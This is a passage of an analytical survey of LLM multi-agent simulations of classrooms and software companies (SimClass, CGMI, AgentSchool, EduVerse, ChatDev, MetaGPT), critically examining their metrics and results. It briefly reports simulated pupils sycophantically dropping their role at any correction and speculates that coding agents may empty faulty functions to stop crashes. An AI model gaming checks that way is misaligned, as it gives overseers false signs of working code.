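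This is reasonable evidence that personas make the pupils sound different. It is weak evidence about the tree itself, because the ablation removed the trait scores and the memory checks together, and the results are a few quotations from single lessons. A one-line biography might have worked just as well. Limiting what a simulated pupil knows is a separate problem, which a distinctive voice does not solve.

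### SimClass: a hidden manager

*Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) describes SimClass, a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing that gives a student a set of slides and a group chat with six agents. The teacher presents the material and answers questions, and an assistant adds information and keeps order. The other four are classmates: a class clown who livens things up, a deep thinker who raises counterexamples, a note taker who posts summaries, and an inquisitive mind who asks unexpected questions. The paper appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

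Zhang and colleagues contrast a class with a simulated software team, whose agents follow a standard procedure. In a class, the right moment to speak depends on what has just happened. They therefore added a manager agent, which the student cannot see, to choose each speaker. It works from the state of the class:

Sₜ = {Cₜ, Hₜ | R}

*C* is the material taught so far, *H* is the conversation and *R* is the set of roles. The manager uses this state to choose a pair (aₜ, fₜ), where aₜ is the next agent to act and fₜ is what it should do. Only the teacher can present the script for a slide or move to the next slide, but any agent can join the discussion. After each action, the system waits until the student types something or a set time runs out. The manager then chooses again from the updated state.

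In one exchange, the teacher mentions "exploding" gradients, a numerical problem in training neural networks, and the student asks whether they really explode. The teacher explains the term and mentions backpropagation, then explains that too when the student asks what it is. The note taker then offers a summary. The discussion was unscripted, but the lesson could resume from the same slide.

SimClass fixes the order of topics but not the order of speakers. Human teachers write the slides and scripts beforehand, and the class moves forward only when the teacher agent turns a page. The agents can therefore return to the lesson after a digression, such as a student's remark about wanting to eat steak. CGMI relies more on its agents' judgement, because one agent writes the plan and another decides when each stage is over. The flexible order of speakers in SimClass adds waiting time, since the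 manager and every speaker each need a call to the model.

Later systems differ in which component controls the conversation. In MAIC, a successor to SimClass, "director" agents choose who speaks and set the pace of the class, according to *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). *OnlineMate* (2025) uses a behaviour controller to determine each agent's actions and a context manager to determine what information each agent receives. In *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds Using LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the teacher agent controls the pace by assessing how much students are participating and then choosing among three types of action. In *AgentSchool* (2026), agents propose actions such as asking a question or changing the topic, and the simulator validates them.

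Some designers still prefer a fixed order. *MASTER* (2025) uses rules to set who speaks in each kind of lesson, and gives an agent a different prompt at each turn. Its lessons produce training data for language models, so it doesn't have to handle interruptions from a human student. Fixed rules also make it easier to repeat a lesson and change one thing at a time. With a manager agent, two runs may differ because the manager chose differently, even if the personas and slides stayed the same.

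### What the human students did

In the SimClass experiments, Zhang and colleagues recruited over 400 university students for two online courses, one on artificial intelligence and one on how to study at university. Of these, 118 finished every chapter, 77 in the AI course and 41 in the study-skills course. The agents ran on GLM-4, a Chinese model. Another 48 students took part in an ablation study, which covered only the first chapter of a course and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. All participants were paid.

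In the AI course, students took a multiple-choice quiz after each of six chapters and had to select every correct answer to get the mark. Average quiz scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, with an overall mean of 0.68. Students scored 0.65 on a final exam that drew on the earlier quizzes, so they had evidently retained most of what they could already answer. But Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a pre-course test or with students who learned the material another way. The scores therefore can't show how much SimClass taught the students, or whether the agents taught them better than the slides alone would have. For the study-skills course, the evidence consists of students' own reports. One student, for example, reported working with more focus after starting a journal.

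The ablation study compared three versions of the class: the full one, one without classmates, and an uninterrupted lecture in which students could not type. Removing the classmates reduced the average length of the human students' messages from 18.9 to 13.9 words in the AI course, and from 15.5 to 8.2 in the study-skills course. In a survey, students rated the full class higher than the other versions for helping them understand the material and for creating a credible social setting. They rated all three versions well for keeping to the purpose of the lesson, a result Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the scripts.

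The simulated classmates probably encourage people to write more. The drop was large and occurred in both courses, though the 48 participants were split across three versions and two courses, so each group was small. Longer messages might reflect more thought, or people may match the length of the messages around them, and the classmates' messages averaged well over 100 words. The ablation study also did not measure learning. Its short test was used to remove participants who had paid too little attention, so it is unclear whether the classmates helped anyone remember more.

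Zhang and colleagues report that students in the online AI course who sent more messages, or longer ones, tended to do better in the quizzes. The correlation was about 0.33 for each measure, so each accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores (0.33 squared). Zhang and colleagues conclude that more interaction improves learning outcomes, but the correlation cannot establish this. Students who already know the subject may find it easier to ask questions, and conscientious students may both write more and study harder.

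Dropouts also make the correlation harder to interpret. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, examined the AI course on MAIC, where 76 of 186 students dropped out, including 34 who never completed a chapter. Students who got further tended to send more and longer messages, so a sample of finishers contains too few quiet students. Nobody knows how the missing students would have scored, so the true correlation could be weaker or stronger.

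Wang and colleagues also found that students' own ratings of their motivation, persistence and confidence had little to do with how far they got, which weakens the explanation that motivated students do more of everything. But a questionnaire at the start of a course may be a poor measure of motivation. Quiet students can also finish a course. Hao and colleagues sorted 110 students who had finished one into three groups: "active questioners", "responsive navigators" and "silent listeners". An experiment that randomly encouraged some students to write more would be a better test of whether talking helps.

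### Measuring classroom talk

Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used the Flanders Interaction Analysis System to describe their lessons. The education researcher Ned Flanders developed it around 1960 for observers of ordinary classrooms. It has ten categories, which Li, Zhao and Chen (2011) set out in *Beyond research*:

| Speaker | Type of influence | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Indirect | 1. Accepts a student's feelings; 2. Praises or encourages; 3. Accepts or uses a student's ideas; 4. Asks a question |
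| Teacher | Direct | 5. Lectures; 6. Gives directions; 7. Criticises or asserts authority |
| Student | | 8. Responds to the teacher; 9. Speaks on their own initiative |
| Nobody | | 10. Silence or confusion |

The observer writes down a category number every three seconds, then groups the numbers into overlapping pairs. The sequence 5, 5, 4, 8, 3 gives the pairs 5–5, 5–4, 4–8 and 8–3. A matrix counts each pair, with the earlier category in the row and the later one in the column. The cell for 4–8 shows how often a question led directly to an answer, and a high count in 9–9 means students kept talking on their own initiative.

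Four ratios summarise the result. Write *n* with a category number for the count in that category, and *N* for the total:

teacher's share = (n₁ + … + n₇) / N

students' share = (n₈ + n₉) / N

indirect-to-direct ratio = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄) / (n₅ + n₆ + n₇)

student initiation = n₉ / (n₈ + n₉)

In CGMI's first lesson, the four indirect categories made up 25.09% of the talk (0.35%, 19.08%, 3.89% and 1.77%). Lecturing, directions and criticism made up 34.98%, so the ratio of indirect to direct teacher talk was 0.72. Pupils' responses made up 28.62% of the talk and their initiatives 11.31%, so initiatives were 28% of pupil talk.

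The table below gives the same ratios for all three CGMI lessons and both SimClass courses. Zhang and colleagues took the comparison figures for expert and novice human teachers from earlier research. The last row comes from *Analyzing Teacher–Student Verbal Interaction in Elementary Chinese Comprehensive Class* (2025), which coded a 45-minute demonstration lesson with an experienced teacher and eight foreign students learning Chinese. All the figures exclude silence.

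| Class | Teacher's share of talk | Indirect-to-direct ratio | Student initiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGMI, lesson 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| CGMI, lesson 2 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| CGMI, lesson 3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimClass, AI course | 0.816 | 0.058 | 0.896 |
| SimClass, study skills | 0.863 | 0.124 | 0.917 |
| Expert human teachers | 0.771 | 1.473 | 0.121 |
| Novice human teachers | 0.826 | 0.885 | 0.106 |
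| Human teacher, Chinese lesson | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Shi and colleagues report that pupils did 23.53% of the talking, but this figure counts only their responses. Including talk that pupils initiated raises the average over the three lessons to about 39%.

Human lessons vary so much that a simulation can match one and miss another. CGMI's ratios resemble those of the Chinese lesson but not those of the expert teachers. Even the resemblance to the Chinese lesson is partly superficial, because lessons with similar ratios can sound quite different. In the Chinese lesson, 151 of the teacher's 402 coded intervals were indirect, and 89 of those, 22% of the teacher's talk, were questions. In CGMI, questions make up only 2% to 3% of Mrs. Smith's talk, and most of her indirect influence is praise. Some of this difference comes from the coding, since an observer who records one category every three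 seconds will miss many quick comments like "very good", while Shi and colleagues had every sentence coded. Still, constant praise seems more typical of a chat model than of a mathematics teacher.

### Why SimClass looks so unlike a human class

Zhang and colleagues point out that the teacher's share of talk in SimClass is close to that of the expert and novice teachers. The match may depend on what is counted, though. They had GPT-4 label the interactions, apparently message by message, and in the ablation study the teacher's messages in the AI course averaged 353 words, while the students' averaged 19. Counting words would give the teacher a much larger share.

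The other two ratios are far from the human ones. The AI course's indirect-to-direct ratio of 0.058 means that about 5% of the teacher's talk (0.058 / 1.058) was indirect, compared with 11% for the study-skills course, 47% for the novice teachers and 60% for the experts. Labelling errors cannot account for this gap. GPT-4 agreed with a human expert on 92 of 100 examples, and even if the other 8% of labels had all marked indirect remarks as direct, the ratio for the AI course would be only about 0.18.

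The teacher agent spends most of the lesson presenting a prepared script for the slides, which counts as lecturing however lively the wording. Zhang and colleagues give the script as part of the reason the agent lectures so much. The agent can praise a student or take up an idea only after someone has spoken.

They interpret the high rate of initiation more favourably, as a sign of a "more democratic" environment in which students feel comfortable speaking up. But the chat is voluntary, and an agent reading a script seldom calls on anybody, so there is little for students to respond to. The difference becomes clearer when the ratios are turned back into shares of all talk:

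| | Students respond | Students initiate |
|---|---|---|
| SimClass, AI course | 0.184 × 0.104 = 1.9% | 0.184 × 0.896 = 16.5% |
| Expert human teachers | 0.229 × 0.879 = 20.1% | 0.229 × 0.121 = 2.8% |

Answers make up most student talk in the experts' classes but almost none in SimClass. A teacher who rarely asks questions lowers the indirect-to-direct ratio and also raises the initiation ratio, because students give fewer answers. The two unusual results therefore partly share a cause.

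The 16.5% points to more unprompted talk than in the experts' classes, but not all of it comes from people. These ratios seem to describe the whole class, including the four simulated classmates, since Zhang and colleagues present the human users' interactions in a separate matrix. Two of the classmates are prompted to behave in ways that add to the initiation count: the inquisitive mind asks questions, and the deep thinker raises counterexamples. The separate matrix shows that the human students asked the teacher questions and talked with the classmates, but the 0.896 does not measure how much more readily they did so than students in an ordinary classroom.

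CGMI offers some evidence that the script is the cause. Its teacher agent, Mrs. Smith, works from an outline and makes up the wording during the lesson, and between 32% and 42% of her talk is indirect, even with an older model. The comparison is rough because the pupils, subjects and coding methods all differ. A cleaner test would add questions to the student to SimClass's slides and change nothing else, including the model and the personas. If the script is the main cause, the ratio of indirect to direct teacher talk should rise and student initiation should fall.

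## Simulated pupils: can a model play someone who knows less?

A pupil in a CGMI lesson can sound shy or anxious and still have full knowledge of quadratic equations, because the underlying model has it. A model can use its knowledge when playing a teacher or a recruiter, but to play a pupil it has to hide most of that knowledge, make the mistakes a learner would make, and improve at a believable pace. Telling it to act like a weak student doesn't remove any knowledge, so it has to keep up the act through every later question and hint. If it doesn't, the simulation is little use for trying out teaching methods, because pupils who recover from any mistake will make every method look good.

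### Feigned ignorance

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will work out 82 − 25 as 63 instead of 57. A hint about borrowing from the tens should help this pupil, while one about an unrelated mistake should not. The feedback "that's not correct, try again" gives the pupil little to work with.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a test. They prompted seven models to play a pupil who had just given a wrong answer, then supplied targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. *F* is the share of cases in which the pupil switched to the right answer, with a letter for the type of feedback:

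selective flip score = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A score near zero means that the content of the feedback made no difference. These are results for arithmetic problems:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Models that could solve the problems more easily were generally less selective about which corrections they responded to. They seem to treat any correction as a cue to stop playing the pupil and work out the answer. Asking the pupil to explain its mistake first did not help. Several of the stronger models explained the misconception coherently, then abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected.

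The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because the prompt gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Do and colleagues also did not give the test to real pupils, so nobody knows how pupils would score. Still, it is hard to believe that 93% of pupils with a genuine misconception would get the sum right after a teacher says "try again", though some children do spot a slip that way.

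Training can make a simulated pupil more stubborn. A small Qwen model gained 0.555 on the arithmetic score after training on example replies, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the researchers' rule about when a pupil should give way. The gain shows that a model can learn the rule, but not whether children follow it.

### Four ways to restrain a pupil

Designers have tried four main remedies, often in combination.

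A written ability profile describes what the pupil finds hard. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 did not produce a plausible mix of programming bugs by default, but did better when the prompt listed common errors and how often they occur. Listing frequencies can make the errors of a whole class look realistic, but someone has to know the real frequencies beforehand.

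Personality scales, such as the Big Five ratings in CGMI, affect how a pupil talks and joins in, but they give almost no information about whether the pupil can subtract.

An explicit record stores the pupil's knowledge outside the model, concept by concept, and updates it during the lesson. AgentSchool works this way.

The last remedy is to use the past answers of real learners. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes two systems that do this. In Classroom Simulacra, one agent predicts a student's answers, checks them against the real ones and writes a reflection. A second agent then uses the reflection to predict again. Agent4Edu gives each simulated learner a memory and corrects the learner when its behaviour differs from the real student's.

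*Edu-Theater* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each learner as a database of past answers, so no model has to pretend to know less than it does. The program first groups learners with similar histories and gives each group its own teacher agent. The teacher agent looks up a few informative answers from each learner and predicts how that learner would do on a new task. However, these simulated learners cannot hold a conversation.

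### Simulated and real pupils on the same problem

Researchers have often not checked simulated learners against real ones. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite a review of studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, before the current models. Almost half of those studies had no formal validation.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on maths problems. In 382 of these chats, models read the conversation up to a given point and wrote the pupil's next message, which the researchers compared with what the pupil had actually written.

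| Method | Same type of message | Right or wrong, as the pupil was | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, Big Five ratings | 53% | 60% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, summary of the pupil's behaviour in the same chat | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats | 67% | 57% | 6.6% |

The last column covers only the messages in which the real pupil made a mistake. Prompted models almost never made the same mistake unless the prompt summarised the pupil's behaviour in that chat, and even then they did so less than a fifth of the time. They scored better at matching whether the pupil was right or wrong, mostly because both pupils and models were usually right. The Big Five ratings barely helped, even though a model had estimated them from the complete chat, including the part to be predicted.

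GPT-5 mini decided whether two errors matched. Three people who had taught or tutored maths checked a sample and found a similar pattern, with errors matching 4% of the time for simple instructions and 24% for the summary. Real pupils wrote about four words at a time, while GPT-4.1, given a sample chat to imitate, wrote eleven. When a tutor asked one pupil to enter an answer if happy with it, the pupil wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini, playing the same pupil, wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option.

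Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100%, because a pupil might not make the same mistake twice. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that the highest achievable score is unknown. A plausible error may be enough for trying out a lesson, but a tutor rehearsing for a particular child needs that child's errors, which prompting does not supply.

More data on each learner helps. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. They trained a model on the pooled records of many learners, then specialised it for each person using their own records. In chess, the second stage used 1,000 records per player.

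StudentSim's chess simulators chose the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when prompted to play as the same people. Maia2, an existing program trained on human games and adjusted for skill, reached 45%. Most of the advantage over prompting therefore seems to come from training on human play in general, with a smaller gain from modelling the individual. StudentSim also simulated students better than GPT-5.4 did in English writing and maths.

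Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator adopts the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. In chess, StudentSim did so 91% of the time and GPT-5.4 72%. They count a high rate as a success because they want to use the simulators to train AI tutors. By the reasoning of Do and colleagues, a high rate could equally be a warning, since a pupil who gives in to every correction would score 100%. The chess measure doesn't show how the real players would have responded to advice, because it compares the simulator's new move with a chess engine's recommendation, and a language model wrote the guidance.

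### AgentSchool: keeping a record of what each pupil knows

*AgentSchool*, published in May 2026, tries to make learning a change in stored data. Each pupil has a memory, a set of reasoning methods, a list of misconceptions and a map of linked concepts. Every concept on the map has a mastery score μ between 0 and 1, which the program updates as follows:

μ ← μ + αqr − βd + γs

Here *q* is the quality and relevance of the teaching, *r* is how much the pupil took in, *d* is forgetting or interference, and *s* is help from a teacher or classmate. The parameters α, β and γ set how quickly each pupil learns, forgets and benefits from help. Because *q* and *r* are multiplied, a good explanation that the pupil ignores adds nothing. Each misconception has its own entry, with the pupil's belief, the correct statement, the evidence for the misconception and a score for its persistence.

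This makes a pupil's progress easy to inspect, but the same kind of model still writes the pupil's lines. The program infers *r* from those lines, so if the model includes something the pupil should not know, the program may record it as learning.

The teacher agent cannot see the record directly and has to estimate it from the pupils' behaviour. It then plans, teaches, adjusts its support and stores reflections for the next lesson. Its design follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. AgentSchool expresses the fit between a task and a pupil as

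fit = exp(−(d − (μ + δ))² / 2σ²)

where *d* now stands for the difficulty of the task, δ for the extra difficulty the pupil can manage with help, and σ for how far a task may miss the ideal level. Suppose μ is 0.3, δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1. A task of difficulty 0.5 fits perfectly and scores 1, while one of difficulty 0.7 scores only 0.14. The teacher is not required to choose the task with the highest score.

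The researchers tested the system on a middle-school geography lecture. They paired their own simulated pupils and simpler baseline pupils with three teachers: the adaptive one, a baseline agent and a fixed script. The table gives the pupils' average mastery at the end, with five underlying models.

| Model | AgentSchool pupils, adaptive teacher | AgentSchool pupils, baseline teacher | AgentSchool pupils, script | Baseline pupils, all three teachers |
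|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.13–0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13–0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16–0.20 |

AgentSchool's pupils ended with higher mastery than the baseline pupils in every matching pair. The adaptive teacher made no consistent difference. Averaged over the five models, pupils reached a mastery of 0.27 with the adaptive teacher, 0.27 with the baseline teacher and 0.28 with the script. The adaptive teacher had the best results with Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, the script with Claude and Gemini, and the baseline teacher with DeepSeek.

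The number of misconceptions depended heavily on the model. With the scripted teacher, AgentSchool's pupils had 44 misconceptions when run on GPT-5 and 2 when run on Gemini. GPT-5 also produced larger concept maps, which leave more room for errors. The baseline pupils had exactly 2 misconceptions in all 15 conditions, which looks more like a fixed setting than a result of the lessons.

A set procedure extracted these figures from the simulation's own transcripts and logs, without any comparison with real pupils, and *AgentSchool* states that nobody has yet calibrated them on long-term classroom data. Higher mastery therefore does not show that the simulation is realistic, since real pupils might learn less from the same lecture. The irrelevant-feedback test used by Do and colleagues would show whether the stored misconceptions actually restrain the model.

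### Cliques, onlookers and opinion leaders

AgentSchool also simulates recess. Over 300 rounds, agents start, join or leave conversations according to their interests and personalities, and the program tracks the strength of each relationship. The researchers ran the simulation with a group of 11, another group of 11 with two aggressive members, and a group of 30.

Introverted agents often began alone, made a few contacts and stayed at the edge of the group. The aggressive agents lost ties while the others grew closer. In the group of 30, pairs and small cliques formed around a few well-connected agents. The researchers describe these well-connected agents as potential opinion leaders.

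The evidence here is an interpretation of network diagrams based on theories about classrooms, with no data from a real playground. Some of the results also follow from the simulation's rules. Friendly exchanges strengthen a tie and conflict weakens it, so aggressive agents should lose ties. The others may grow closer because they spend more of their conversations with one another. The experiment identified agents with many strong ties as opinion leaders but did not test whether other agents adopted their opinions.

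### EduVerse: personalities in a Chinese lesson

*EduVerse* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) puts more weight on personality. It simulates middle-school Chinese lessons with a teacher and six pupils, each with Big Five scores, a thinking style and a level of motivation. At every step, a pupil plans what to do, monitors how it went and adjusts. GPT-4 supplies most of the content, and a second model, trained on over 6,000 utterances from real Chinese classes, adapts the style.

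Ma and colleagues compared their simulated lessons with real ones, one for each of three types of text. They counted how often the class completed an exchange in which the teacher asks a question, a pupil responds and the teacher gives feedback. The simulated figures are averages over three seating plans.

| Text | Complete exchanges, simulated | Complete exchanges, real | Teacher feedback, simulated | Teacher feedback, real |
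|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrical prose | 0.336 | 0.486 | 0.293 | 0.703 |
| Argumentative essay | 0.554 | 0.417 | 0.335 | 0.583 |
| Foreign fiction | 0.379 | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.515 |

The rates of complete exchanges match closely only in the fiction lesson, though Ma and colleagues describe them as a close match. Real teachers gave feedback more often in all three lessons. The entry for real pupils' responses is blank, so there is no human comparison for the pupils' part of the exchange.

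There is also a problem with the measure. Ma and colleagues define it as the share of steps with a complete exchange, which has to begin with the teacher. Complete exchanges therefore can't be more frequent than the teacher's opening moves, but in six of the nine simulated lessons they were. This makes the match weak evidence even about the form of the lesson.

An ablation gives more direct evidence about feigned ignorance. Removing the module that governs pupils' thinking raised the share of "higher-order" thinking, such as analysis and evaluation, from 0.21 to 0.82 in the fiction lesson and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the prose lesson. Ma and colleagues say the pupils then resembled experts, which fits the idea that a model plays too clever a pupil unless restrained. However, the prompts ask each agent to classify its own thinking, so the change may partly be in how the agents describe themselves.

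Ma and colleagues also report that pupils made progress over four lessons. They define their measure as the share of changes in behaviour, emotion and thinking that were for the better. Its average rose from 0.28 in the first lesson to 0.45 in the third, then fell to 0.39 in the fourth. But the individual figures don't fit this definition either. The pupil Zhang Jie scores 0.966 for emotion in the first lesson, which would require at least 28 improvements for each setback. On a scale with only three emotional states, improvements can outnumber setbacks by at most two. The figures look more like the share of time that pupils spent in a good state. Ma and colleagues also did not follow any real pupils over the same four lessons, so their results can't show whether the simulated ones learned at a believable pace.

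## Software companies: how a fixed workflow directs the agents

A model playing a programmer doesn't have to hide what it knows, and anyone can check its work by running the program. The difficulty in a simulated software company is coordinating several agents so that they turn a one-line request into files that work together, without losing track of what they agreed or talking indefinitely. Early systems handled this with a workflow, a fixed order of steps that the team must follow.

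### ChatDev makes a board game

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a small company that takes a request such as "develop a Gomoku game" and returns a program with a manual. The company follows the waterfall model, an old software development method in which each phase starts only when the previous one has ended. Its phases are design, coding, testing and documentation. Each phase is divided into smaller tasks, and two agents handle each task: an instructor that says what to do and an assistant that does it.

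The company has seven personas: a chief executive, a chief product officer, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer, a tester and a designer. Each persona is a short job description in the first person; the reviewer's, for example, includes helping programmers fix bugs and make the code more robust. The opening prompt for a task adds the goal, the rules of the conversation and the condition for ending the conversation. The two agents assigned to the task then talk without human help.

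Gomoku is a game in which two players try to place five stones in a row on a grid. Qian and colleagues printed the dialogue that produced one, somewhat abridged:

1. Design. The executives agree that the product should be a desktop application and that Python should be the language. In another chat they come up with three extra features: visual themes, avatars for the players, and power-ups.
2. Coding. The chief technology officer asks the programmer for complete code with a graphical interface. The programmer outlines three components (the board, the flow of the game and the interface) and writes them. A further chat produces a list of images, such as a board and a victory message, and the programmer builds them into the interface.
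3. Testing. The reviewer reads the code without running it and finds that two functions are empty, one for detecting a win and one for detecting a full board. The programmer fills them in. The program then runs and crashes, because one file uses a name that it never defined or imported. The tester explains the error message, and the programmer adds an import.
4. Documentation. The programmer lists the software libraries that the game needs, and the executives produce a user manual.

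The agents make many decisions, but only about the task in the current prompt. ChatDev's code fixes the order of the phases, so no agent could decide to skip brainstorming for a basic Gomoku game. The brainstorming seems to have achieved little, as the manual mentions none of the three features.

### How a chat ends and what it passes on

ChatDev's chats run in the same loop as CAMEL's, with the instructor giving an instruction and the assistant then answering. One equation in the 2023 version reverses the two agents, but the accompanying text describes this order. ChatDev also borrows CAMEL's style of prompt to keep the agents in their roles.

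The record of a chat would soon become too long to pass through the whole company. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in a revised version of *ChatDev*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL, reduced the workflow to design, coding and testing. In that version, agents remember the full conversation within a phase, but later phases receive only the conclusions:

opening of phase *i* + 1 = prompt for phase *i* + 1, plus the conclusions of phases 1 to *i*

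This keeps the agents focused on the current task, but it can also lose details that matter. In the Gomoku dialogue, for example, one agent recommends Python with Pygame, a library for writing games, but the conclusion of the chat is only "Python". The programmer is then prompted to choose a suitable framework for the interface and chooses tkinter, a different library. In the documentation phase, the list of required libraries includes both, along with several that a board game has no obvious use for. Tkinter normally comes with Python and is not available through pip, Python's standard package installer, so a user who followed the manual would probably get an error.

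Because so much depends on the conclusion, the agents need a clear way to state it. The prompt for the first design chat requires either agent, once they agree, to end the discussion by writing the word END in angle brackets, followed by the decision. A simple program can then detect the end by searching for this marker, without understanding the discussion. Unlike CAMEL's completion marker, which only ended a conversation, ChatDev's also labels the result for the next phase.

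Agents sometimes omit the phrase. In the brainstorming chat, the agents move from the three features to assigning a development team and setting milestones, and one praises the other's thorough approach, but neither writes the phrase. Qian and colleagues also saw agents thank each other repeatedly without ending the chat, much as CAMEL's agents did. Their remedy is a step called self-reflection, in which an agent receives the transcript as if it were a new question and extracts the conclusion. In the brainstorming chat, this step recovers the three features.

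Like CAMEL's marker, the phrase does not prove that the work is good, and these agents agree very easily. In the printed design phase, no agent objects to any proposal. In the revised version, a coding task ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged or after ten rounds, so stopping does not depend on the agents agreeing.

ChatDev also relaxes CAMEL's ban on instructions from the assistant by letting the assistant briefly take the lead and ask for missing details before it answers. For instance, if the instructor tells it to repair a faulty import, it can first ask for the exact name of the library and the relevant class. It can ask again after the instructor replies, and it delivers the code once this exchange is over. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination" because a model given a vague instruction may otherwise make up the details.

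### What ChatDev's results depend on

In the 2023 tests, ChatDev wrote programs for 70 requests. Each request took an average of about 410 seconds and cost about $0.30, and about 87% of the programs ran. Models have since changed so much that the time and cost are only of historical interest.

The revised version compares its system with two rivals on 1,200 software requests. GPT-Engineer is a single agent that writes a whole project in one step, and MetaGPT is another simulated company. All three ran on GPT-3.5.

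| System | No placeholders in the code | Program runs | Similarity to the request | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.502 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 0.483 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |

Quality is the product of the other three columns, so ChatDev's score is 0.560 × 0.880 × 0.802 = 0.395. Most of its lead comes from the share of programs that run. Without that factor, the scores would be 0.45 for ChatDev, 0.40 for GPT-Engineer and 0.37 for MetaGPT.

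None of the three measures checks whether a program does what the user wanted. "Similarity to the request" compares numerical representations of the request and the code, so a game with the wrong rules could still score well. Direct comparisons between programs partly address this problem. Human judges chose ChatDev's program over MetaGPT's in 88% of cases, and GPT-4 chose it in 57%.

Qian and colleagues then removed parts of the system, or stopped the workflow early:

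| Version | No placeholders | Program runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.395 |
| Stops after the first draft of the code | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.251 |
| Stops after filling gaps in the code | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.369 |
| Stops after review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.372 |
| No requests for missing details | 0.470 | 0.840 | 0.309 |
| No role descriptions | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.221 |

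Overall quality rises with each phase. Review and testing raise the share of programs that run from 74% to 88%, but the share without placeholder code falls from 62.5% to 56%, possibly because an agent can stop a crash by replacing a faulty function with an empty one.

ChatDev's lead over its rivals must come mainly from something before the testing phase, such as the prompts, or from how well each system's output suited the test environment. Its first drafts already ran 77% of the time, about twice as often as the rivals' finished programs, although all the systems used the same model.

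Removing the role descriptions hurt performance the most, but the descriptions contained instructions about the work as well as job titles. Qian and colleagues report that a programmer with a stated preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without a role wrote programs that ran only in a text window. A reviewer described as careful about bugs found more of them. Because the ablation removed the instructions and the titles together, it cannot show whether the titles make a model a better programmer. A fairer test would keep the instructions and delete only the sentence that says who the agent is.

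### MetaGPT: documents instead of conversation

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, kept the company but removed most of the conversation. They worried that chatting agents would drift into small talk, and that details would become distorted from one agent to the next, as in a game of telephone. In MetaGPT, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, each agent instead produces a document with a set structure:

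1. The product manager writes a requirements document with goals, descriptions of what users want to do, competing products and a ranked list of features.
2. The architect turns it into a design, with a list of files, the data structures, and a diagram of how the parts call one another.
3. The project manager divides the design into tasks, one for each file.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The quality assurance engineer writes tests and looks for bugs.

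All documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds it needs, so the architect follows the product manager's documents and can ignore the test reports. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived, so the documents determine the order in which the agents work. A step ends when its document is finished, so no closing phrase is needed. Hong and colleagues added a stricter rule for code, which requires the engineer to test its own program and repair it until the tests pass or it has made three further attempts.

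The appendix of *MetaGPT* traces a request for a drawing program through the company, but the documents do not match. The requirements and design describe a colour meter, a tool that reports the colour under the mouse pointer, while the task list and code are for a drawing program. Hong and colleagues probably combined documents from two projects by mistake. The example still shows what each document looks like, but not how accurately the agents pass on a request.

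Running on GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of those in MBPP on the first attempt. Letting the engineer agent run its code added 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points to these scores, respectively. Both benchmarks consist of short programming exercises that ask for single functions, which hardly require a simulated company.

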